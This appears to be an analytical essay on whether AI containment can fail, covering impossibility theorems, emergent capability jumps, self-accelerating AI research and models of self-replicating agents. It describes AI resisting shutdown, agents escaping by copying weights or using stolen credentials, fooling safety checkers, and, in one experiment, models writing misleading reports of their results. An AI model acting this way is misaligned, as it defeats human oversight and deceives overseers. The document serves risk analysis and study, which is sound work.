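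This extends the original result but leaves ways around it. A gate can block any rewrite it cannot prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem no longer applies if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, though this limits self-improvement somewhat. They could also halt the system after each change and check it again, which would cause delays. Whether a particular system ever goes wrong remains, in Gumbau Mezquita's words, "an empirical question".

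Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems matters more in practice. If a checker observes a system's behaviour on a finite list of inputs, someone can build a system that behaves perfectly on the list and badly elsewhere. Passing a test therefore never proves that a system is safe, however long the test. The paper goes too far in applying this conclusion to every checker that finishes, because a checker that reads the code can sometimes cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, no test could try every whole number on a program that doubles its input, but one line of algebra shows that the result is always even.

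### Haider's five limits

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider combines the incomputability result with four other limits to argue that "complete control" is impossible. Complete control means that people can fully predict an AI's actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. Containment can succeed without full prediction, so some of the five limits matter much more to it than others.

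The argument from incompleteness has the least bearing on containment. Haider starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable, and compares this to the order "Disobey this order", which nobody can obey. But an operator has no need to give that order, and its impossibility does not make "stay off the network" impossible to obey. In practice, Gödel's theorem does mean that some safe systems may have no proof of safety within a given set of rules, so a cautious gate that required such a proof would reject them.

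Indeterminacy is the difficulty of reducing morality to rules. Haider's example is a self-driving car that must either hit a group of pedestrians or crash and endanger its passengers. Indeterminacy is a serious problem for an AI that has to make moral decisions, and for anyone who has to define harm for a checker. It matters much less for a physical limit, since people can keep a machine disconnected without agreeing on a theory of ethics.

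Haider argues for unverifiability using Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. An AI that reasons within such a system therefore cannot, in general, prove that everything the system proves is true. This makes it hard for an AI to justify trusting a more powerful successor merely because the successor acts only on proofs. Haider concludes that no AI can reliably prove itself safe, but the theorem does not stop the AI or somebody else from directly proving a particular safety property.

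Of the five limits, incorrigibility, or resistance to correction, has the most direct practical relevance. Haider cites a simulation by Ryan Carey in which an AI that was supposed to follow shutdown commands could ignore them if its designers had specified its rewards badly. Nate Soares and colleagues studied a design that makes an AI indifferent to being switched off. Such an AI would not make even a small effort to keep its off switch working, so it might build successors without one. These findings show how particular designs fail but don't prove that every design must. Incorrigibility is also the only one of the five limits that clearly depends on an AI's ability, because resistance matters only if the AI can act on it.

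Haider argues that because perfect control is out of reach, people should put their effort into monitoring, human oversight and imperfect verification that reduces the risk.

### Why the proof contains no threshold in ability

The proof does not depend on how capable a program is. HaltHarm could be a few lines long, and the theorem applies to a checker for phone apps as much as to a checker for a superintelligence. The proof assumes only that a superintelligence can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Apart from their finite memory, ordinary computers have been able to do this since the 1940s, so if this assumption marks a threshold, they have already crossed it. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine.

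Manuel Alfonseca told Yuan (2021) that it would also be impossible to fully control an AI that was only equal to humans, and asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Nobody can, but prisons hold most of their inmates even though no one predicts everything they will do.

Alfonseca and colleagues similarly concede that people have good reason to feel safe using their phones every day, even though nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war. The researchers doubt that such confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory cannot settle whether it would.

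There is a good reason for their doubt that is not part of the proof. They write that a practical checker would, at best, have a very small error rate. Suppose it wrongly passes one harmful program in a million. That may be tolerable if harmful programs are rare and nobody is looking for the checker's mistakes. But an AI that could generate ten million harmful variants and submit them all would get about ten through, and a more capable one might work out which variant would pass and submit it first.

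## Sudden jumps in ability

The impossibility proofs don't identify a level of ability at which containment fails, so evidence for such a level has to come from measuring what models can do. Some people also warn that ability may increase in jumps, so a model could be harmless in one version and dangerous in the next. Such a jump is often called a phase transition, a term from physics.

### Phase transitions in physics

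A phase transition, such as water freezing, is a sharp change in the bulk behaviour of a very large system. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, distinguishes two kinds. In a first-order transition, a quantity such as density jumps as the temperature or pressure passes a certain value. In a continuous transition, the change is gradual but still has a definite starting point, as when a magnet cooled below its critical temperature gains magnetisation from zero.

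Strictly speaking, only an infinite system can have a phase transition. Physicists calculate a material's bulk properties from a sum with one term, e^(−*H*/*T*), for each possible arrangement of its particles, where *H* is the energy of the arrangement and *T* is the temperature. Each term varies smoothly, so a finite number of them cannot add up to a jump. In a small magnet, the magnetisation passes smoothly through zero as the surrounding magnetic field reverses. The change gets steeper as the number of atoms increases, and in a large enough magnet it looks sudden.

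AI researchers use the term "emergence" more loosely. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, apply it to a dramatic change in behaviour that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems, so the definition depends partly on what observers could predict. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that the word also has a stricter meaning. In complexity science, it means that a simpler description of the whole becomes sufficient, whether or not the change is abrupt. Engineers, for example, can describe flowing water without tracking its molecules.

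At least one result about AI comes closer to the physical sense of a phase transition. *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning* (2024) analyses a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate words to one another. When the amount of training data passes a threshold, the simplified mechanism switches from relying on the positions of words to relying on their meaning. But working language models are far more complicated than this model, which is simple enough to solve with equations.

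### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extending the trend in smaller models' results. They compared models of different sizes on the same tests, measuring size mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

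A failed test can be poor evidence about the next model. When GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and about eight times as much training computation as the largest GPT-3.

The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gets each token right with probability *p*, its chance of getting all *L* tokens of an answer right is roughly *p*ᴸ. If *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of perfect five-token answers goes from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent, while the average number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line, from 2.5 to 1.5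 to 0.5.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. Rescoring the same answers by counting wrong tokens turned the jump into a smooth improvement, and adding more test questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent of the jumps Jason Wei had catalogued appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely. The paper also produced new "emergent" abilities in image models by using a harsh enough score.

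This is strong evidence about the jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined, but they state that language models may still have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, finding that small models were already assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores remained near chance. But they could not predict from this the model size at which scores would rise, which is the main question for a forecaster.

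### Can anyone predict the jumps?

Later work has found irregularities that better scoring does not remove. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39 per cent) as models got better at predicting text. On some of the other 28, scores fell, fluctuated or followed no trend rather than jumping. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more reliable pattern, in which models that predict text equally well have similar abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. The pattern holds only if the models learned from the same data, so it is less useful when a developer changes the data for a new generation.

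Chance explains some of the jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. At many sizes, some models could do the longer sums and others could not, and this split remained when performance was measured on a continuous scale. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Someone who trains one model of each size could therefore see a jump even though the odds of success had changed only a little. The jump in that model is still real. A company that trains a single very large model might at best know the odds that the model will acquire a dangerous skill.

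*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of models during training. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, as the model learned particular attention patterns. This happened at a different time for each random seed, and earlier on average in larger models. When the researchers copied those patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the ability, which is good evidence that the patterns caused it.

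Such internal changes could give warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models with identical settings and used the formation of one attention component to forecast when a related ability would appear. The median warning came 975 training steps ahead, or about 15 per cent of training. In an artificial language designed to defeat the method, the same sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop, though a more elaborate sign gave none. Howe limits the claim to small models and to abilities with known precursors. A skill such as breaking into a network probably draws on many components, and researchers would have to identify them before they could forecast it this way.

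### A task of a hundred steps

All-or-nothing scoring can mislead on a test, but some real tasks are all-or-nothing. For example, an intrusion that takes 100 actions in a row may fail if one of them goes wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves for *n* to find the longest task that a model completes at a given success rate *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p* steps.

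| Success per step | Success on a 100-step task | Task length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 steps |

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites an observation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that each additional nine of reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same engineering effort. If so, the first of two equal efforts would make a hopeless task possible, and the second would make it routine. Steady gains in reliability would therefore produce a real jump in what the system can complete.

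The jump still takes time. For success on the 100-step task to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, errors per step must fall from about 2.3 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, a factor of roughly 22. The factor is almost the same for a 1,000-step task, so a longer task delays the rise without making it sharper by this measure. Adding atoms to a magnet, by contrast, does sharpen its transition. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the testing organisation METR, found that the length of tasks models could complete with 50 per cent success was doubling about every 207 days. If errors halved at that pace, the rise from 10 to 90 per cent would take about two and a half years. At twice the pace it would take 15 months, and anyone who tested models only once a year could easily mistake it for a sudden break.

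The calculation assumes that accuracy per step stays constant and that a single error ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by asking models to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, which requires no planning. Models that answered without first reasoning became less accurate as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Reasoning models avoided that effect, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps. However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) found in experiments with two open reasoning models that asking for twice as many steps lowered average accuracy even on the first steps. Multiplying success rates measured on short tasks can therefore overestimate success on long ones.

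METR's data also don't fit the simple calculation. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains that if the failure rate is constant, the task length for 80 per cent success should be about a third of the length for 50 per cent. METR found that it was only a quarter to a sixth. This could mean that the risk of failure changes during a task, but Zhao proves that a mix of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same kind of curve.

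The second assumption can make the calculation too pessimistic, because agents can notice and fix their mistakes. An agent that gets 90 per cent of steps right has a 0.003 per cent chance of completing the 100-step task. If it learns to catch and fix nine out of ten of its errors, only 1 per cent of steps end in an uncorrected error, and its chance of success rises to 37 per cent. If this checking skill appeared abruptly, as some skills do in small models, the ability to finish long tasks would too.

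### Claude Mythos and software flaws

Hacking provides a recent test of whether larger models' abilities jump suddenly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses finding and exploiting flaws separately. It measures exploitation, the use of a known flaw to make software do something unauthorised, with an index that combines about fifteen sets of tests. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

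The gain in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so more searching could explain much of the increase. Earlier models were also already good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned.

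The UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulated network, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model tested had failed all ten. Small gains in reliability at each step would produce this pattern because they compound over a long attack, but three successes are too few to establish the cause.

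In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the model broke the trend, after accounting for its larger size and the time since earlier models. But he thinks that hacking ability crossed a threshold and became "quite scary". These judgements are compatible because an ability can cross a threshold while staying on its trend.

### What a jump does to containment

A sudden jump in ability gives defenders less warning. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that suddenly gains a dangerous skill as "far more difficult to manage and contain" than one that develops predictably, because it is hard to prepare safeguards for unpredictable changes.

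In the earlier example, AI ability rising from 60 by 5 points a month took eight months to reach fixed defences of 100. A jump worth seven months of progress would take ability straight to 95. Containment would still hold, but the defenders would have only one month left. If they had built defences of only 90, enough for six months of ordinary growth, the same jump would exceed them at once. A jump of 13 months, the top of Epoch AI's interval, would exceed even the defences of 100. Containment fails in these cases because people sized the defences for an earlier level of ability and left too little room for error.

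A jump in ability is also reversible while the developer holds the only copies, since the developer can keep the model switched off or restrict access to it. The restricted release of Mythos Preview gave some defenders time to fix flaws before attackers could use the model. These measures work only if the developer's tests detect the new ability before the model is put to work. The same condition applies to company rules that require stronger safeguards at a given level of ability. Epoch AI concludes that if such abilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

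## AI research that speeds itself up

In the earlier examples, AI's abilities grew at a fixed rate, such as 5 points or 10 per cent a month. If AI systems do some of the research that improves AI, that rate depends on how good those systems already are. People who warn about this feedback usually place the threshold where it becomes strong enough to sustain itself.

### Turing's atomic pile and Good's intelligence explosion

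Turing described a threshold of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), while answering the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to. He compared a mind to an atomic pile, as nuclear reactors were then called, and an idea to a neutron entering the pile from outside. The neutron causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below critical size, but grows until it destroys the pile if the pile is big enough. Turing thought most human minds were "sub-critical", meaning that an idea put to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a small proportion were "super-critical" and might develop a single idea into a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could make a super-critical machine, and left the question open.

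Turing's comparison was about ideas inside one mind. In 1965 Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made a related argument about machines that design machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

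An intelligence explosion does not follow from Good's premises alone. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the improvements can continue forever, but their total will never exceed twice the first. Good also wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

### When each doubling takes less time than the last

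Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, treats as conditional the intelligence explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" happen. The report considers a case in which AI systems can do all AI research and development but the stock of computers is fixed, so only the software can improve. Software here includes training methods, data and the programs that turn a model into an agent. The argument does not require a sudden jump in ability.

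Suppose one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can now run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers will need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers will need four and a half months, so progress slows down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers will finish in a month and a half, and if the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, each later doubling will be quicker still. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the work needed for a doubling grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles each time.

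The general version uses *S* for software efficiency, *R* for all the research done so far and *r* for the returns to research, the number of times *S* doubles when *R* doubles once. In symbols, *S* is proportional to *R*ʳ. The time each doubling takes follows in four steps:

1. For *S* to double, *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before.
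3. Automated researchers work at a rate proportional to *S*, so they work twice as fast after each doubling.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

The threshold is *r* = 1. If the first doubling takes a month, small differences in *r* have these effects:

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First six doublings | Next six doublings |
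|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 9.7 months | 27 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.6 months | 2.3 months |

When *r* is 1.2, the doubling times never total more than about 9.2 months, no matter how many doublings there are. In the model, efficiency therefore becomes infinite within a year, which is impossible on a real computer. Forethought expects *r* to fall as software approaches physical limits and to reach zero at those limits, but sees no good reason to think the limits are only slightly above human ability.

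Even the slow case starts fast. With *r* at 0.8, a 64-fold improvement (six doublings) takes less than ten months. Early measurements would also do little to distinguish the two cases, since the second doubling takes about 36 days in the slow case and 27 in the other.

The initial pace depends on the number of automated researchers rather than on *r*. Forethought put the doubling time of software efficiency in 2025 at roughly six months. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that the same machines could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and perhaps millions within a few years. With that many automated researchers, the doubling time might fall to a month or two. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models the initial pace as 2 to 32 times that of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8 times. Full automation could therefore cause a large,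 one-off speed-up even if *r* is below 1.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* before full automation because the model applies the same law to human research. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28 per cent a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year. These figures give an *r* of about 4, but Forethought is very cautious about the result because the growth of a profession is a crude measure of research effort.

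Forethought also collects more careful estimates from Epoch AI. The central value for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The others are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data that systems need to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The image recognition figure concerns the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one.

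These figures leave out some gains, such as better prompts and new abilities, so Forethought raises its best guess to between 1 and 4. Because the model holds hardware fixed, Forethought then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes values above and below the threshold.

It is also hard to decide what the research consists of. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Automated researchers could certainly filter and organise data, but it is less clear that they could keep finding new material. If they couldn't, an *r* estimated from past progress would be too high.

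### Do researchers also need more computers?

Forethought made its largest downward adjustment to account for the objection that a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computers to run their experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and past software progress came while computing power was growing rapidly.

If doubling the workforce on the same computers makes research only 1.41 times as fast (the square root of 2), each software doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) / 1.41 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only when *r* is above 2. Forethought halved its estimate, which has much the same effect, so anyone who starts from the lower range and also applies this correction would be correcting twice.

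The standard reply is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. Small experiments can stand in for large ones, as when OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers might also plan experiments better and stop failing ones early, or turn to work such as prompting that needs little training. But some methods work only in very large models. Past researchers may also have made the easiest discoveries each time larger computers became available, and fixed hardware would leave no new scale to explore.

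Another obstacle is that a new model can take months to train. Forethought answers that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, they could cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more capable. On this view, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since supplied evidence for both sides. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in ability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Progress therefore doesn't require an ever larger final training run. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with the objection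 that experiments are the bottleneck.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, revisits the dispute after METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Davidson concludes that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of research, although the growth of computing power has not accelerated. This would refute the strongest form of the objection, in which the slower-growing input determines the pace of research. A bottleneck could still appear later, and Davidson always thought this version of the objection more plausible.

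The doubling is uncertain. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only part of progress. Outsiders also cannot check much of Anthropic's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

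### What sped up in 2026?

Public measurements show faster progress in 2026, but people disagree about the cause. The most striking measurement is of pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting unseen text before it is trained to reason and follow instructions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

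gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from about March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. After fixing the problem, the company could apply its accumulated ideas and spare computing power in quick succession. A single bend in a graph fits both explanations, but improvement from a backlog should slow when the backlog runs out, whereas research with *r* above 1 would keep accelerating.

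Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Conversely, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss figures show a break in trend that two broad capability indexes do not. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

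Reinforcement learning may explain earlier accelerations too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures, driven by models trained to reason. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer adds that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a single, roughly twofold speed-up, about a year apart. OpenAI's came first, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it, so Anthropic's may have come from the same change in training, adopted later.

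This explanation would affect estimates of *r*. Davidson splits the feedback into stages: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. If AI labour did not cause the faster progress, the same effort must have produced more than expected, which strengthens the last stage. But the kind of backlog gw describes would not strengthen any of these stages, because it consists of old research taking effect late. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion more likely but still writes that it "could go either way".

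A more direct test is to ask AI to do a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two models were asked to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but only 15 per cent after allowing for how much its method slowed training. According to the full report of the same title (Owen, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, which amounts to no useful improvement.

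Two newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data, and they still did not fully match it. The models therefore had trouble carrying out an idea as well as having one. The experiment covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that models a year earlier would have done far worse. Progress in published discoveries was similarly uneven by August. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software flaws and some acceleration in mathematics, but no dramatic change in optimisation, the field closest to making AI more efficient. Companies may have made discoveries they did not publish.

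Amodei makes the boldest claim, writing that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Epoch AI's result is compatible with this claim. If AI did half the work of research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go twice as fast, even though no AI could yet complete a project alone. Further improvements to AI's half would not increase the pace, because people would still take as long to do theirs. In Forethought's model, the full feedback begins only when people no longer slow the work down.

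### From faster research to failed containment

Containment could still hold even if the acceleration were confirmed. An *r* above 1 describes how fast software improves, and a company that controls its computers can still switch them off. Forethought considers a case in which people hold progress near *r* = 1 by alternately tightening and relaxing restrictions, as governments did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Crossing this threshold would be irreversible only if the resulting systems could prevent people from stopping them.

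The argument that self-accelerating research could put AI beyond control assumes that safeguards improve more slowly than abilities. Amodei makes this connection when he warns that self-improving AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Davidson writes that automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without an intelligence explosion, "and we can't handle that", but he doesn't argue for the second claim there.

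In the earlier example, a margin of 40 points lasted 20 months when abilities rose by 5 points a month and defences by 3. If faster research doubles both rates, the margin lasts 10 months. If it doubles only the rate for abilities, the margin lasts less than six. But if it doubles the rate for abilities and triples the rate for defences, the margin lasts 40 months. Faster research can therefore help or harm containment, depending on how much it increases each rate.

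There are reasons to expect abilities to benefit more than safety. Owen and Bye list improving a defined score among the things AI can already do, and loss is an ideal score. Safety has few such scores, since a test that finds no way out of a container may have missed one. Both models in Epoch AI's experiment reran nearly identical training until chance produced better results, and then wrote misleading reports. A company would soon discover that a method for improving models' abilities did nothing, because the next model would be no better, but it might not notice a useless safeguard until an agent got past it.

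Rules that depend on measurements can also fall behind. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Forethought warns that software progress would make rules based on computing power obsolete. By Kaplan's figures, a rule covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

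But better AI also gives safety researchers better tools and better subjects to study. AI systems can read far more of an agent's activity than people can, and Amodei describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. Companies also decide how many of their automated researchers work on safeguards. Amodei later proposed speed limits on self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) to give such work more time.

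None of this evidence gives the two rates on a common scale. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closest, with measures of how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. But Anthropic published a single snapshot of all three, and it would take a series to show whether oversight is keeping up.

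## Self-sustaining spread of AI agents

Faster research could defeat containment by making each AI system more capable, but copying could defeat it even if abilities stayed the same. If an agent operating outside its limits copies itself, and those copies do the same, the group may grow until nobody can find all of it, or it may die out. The outcome depends mainly on the reproduction number, the average number of new copies each existing copy produces before it is removed. As with the multiplying factor in the earlier outbreak example, the threshold between decline and growth is 1.

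### When additions outpace losses

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) adapts a simple population model from ecology to AI agents. The population consists of "units", which are active AI systems that have a model, tools, memory and a budget for computing power, and that can help to add further units. Copied weights stored on a disk are not a unit, and the population does not grow when an agent moves to another machine or restarts. An agent and the helpers it directs count as one unit if they act as one system.

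Such a population could grow if agents used stolen credentials to run more agents on a company's service, ran a downloadable model on hijacked computers, copied their own weights to an outside server, or recruited other agents that were already running. It shrinks when agents use up their budgets or lose access to their computers, and when people detect them or shut them down.

In the basic version of the model, units act independently. Time passes in intervals as long as an average attempt to add units, and each unit makes one attempt per interval. The result depends on three quantities:

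- *q*, the chance that an attempt succeeds;
- κ (kappa), the average number of units that a success adds;
- μ (mu), the fraction of existing units lost during an interval.

A population of *N* units therefore gains κ*qN* units per interval on average and loses μ*N*. After *t* intervals, the expected population is *N*(0) × e^((κ*q* − μ)*t*), where *N*(0) is the starting number. It grows if *q* is greater than μ/κ.

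Suppose each success adds five agents and half the existing agents disappear in each interval. The population then grows if each agent's chance of success is above 0.5 / 5, or 0.10. If 100 agents each have a 0.08 chance, about 5 remain after 30 intervals. If the chance is 0.12, there are about 2,000, even though 88 per cent of attempts fail, because the successes more than replace the losses.

The reproduction number gives the same threshold in another form. A unit lasts 1/μ intervals on average and adds κ*q* units in each, so its reproduction number is κ*q*/μ. In the example, this number is 0.8 for the shrinking population and 1.2 for the growing one.

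The starting number has no effect on whether this population grows. Ten thousand independent agents with a success chance of 0.08 shrink at the same rate as ten, although they take longer to disappear. (Cooperation can change this, because a larger group may have a better chance of success.)

Defenders can raise the threshold from 0.10 to 0.14 by increasing the loss from 50 to 70 per cent per interval. Agents with a success chance of 0.12 would then start to decline in number, and the population of 2,000 would fall back to about 100 in 30 intervals. Recall would take much longer, since the expected number would take about 76 intervals to drop to one. If κ is no larger than μ, the population cannot grow even when every attempt succeeds.

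The speed of copying also matters, because μ is the loss during one attempt. If defenders remove about 5 per cent of units every hour, μ is about 0.5 for an attempt that takes ten hours and about 0.25 for one that takes five, which halves the threshold. Agents that copy themselves faster can therefore multiply even if a smaller share of their attempts succeeds.

The model holds κ and μ constant, but both could change as a population grows. Suitable computers might run out, which would lower κ. A larger population might be easier to notice, which would raise μ, or it might overwhelm the people responding, which would lower μ. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a "toy theory" and do not use it to make precise predictions.

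### Chance in small populations

The expected number of copies can be misleading when a population starts with only one or two. A single copy might disappear before it reproduces, even if such copies produce more than one successor on average.

The chance of this can be calculated with a simple birth-and-death model, in which copies appear one at a time. With a reproduction number of 1.5, each copy has a 60 per cent chance of producing another before it is removed, and a 40 per cent chance of being removed first. Let *x* be the chance that a line started by one copy dies out. For that to happen, either the first copy is removed before it replicates, or it produces a second copy and both their lines die out, which has a chance of *x*² once there are two copies. So *x* = 0.4 + 0.6*x*², and the relevant solution is two thirds.

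When the reproduction number *R* is above 1, a line started by *n* copies dies out with probability (1/*R*)ⁿ. If *R* is 1.5, that probability is about 67 per cent for a line started by one copy and about 2 per cent for a line started by ten.

Uneven reproduction makes early extinction more likely. If each success adds five copies at once and the reproduction number is still 1.5, successes must be rarer. A line started by one copy then dies out about 87 per cent of the time, and a line started by ten copies dies out about 24 per cent of the time.

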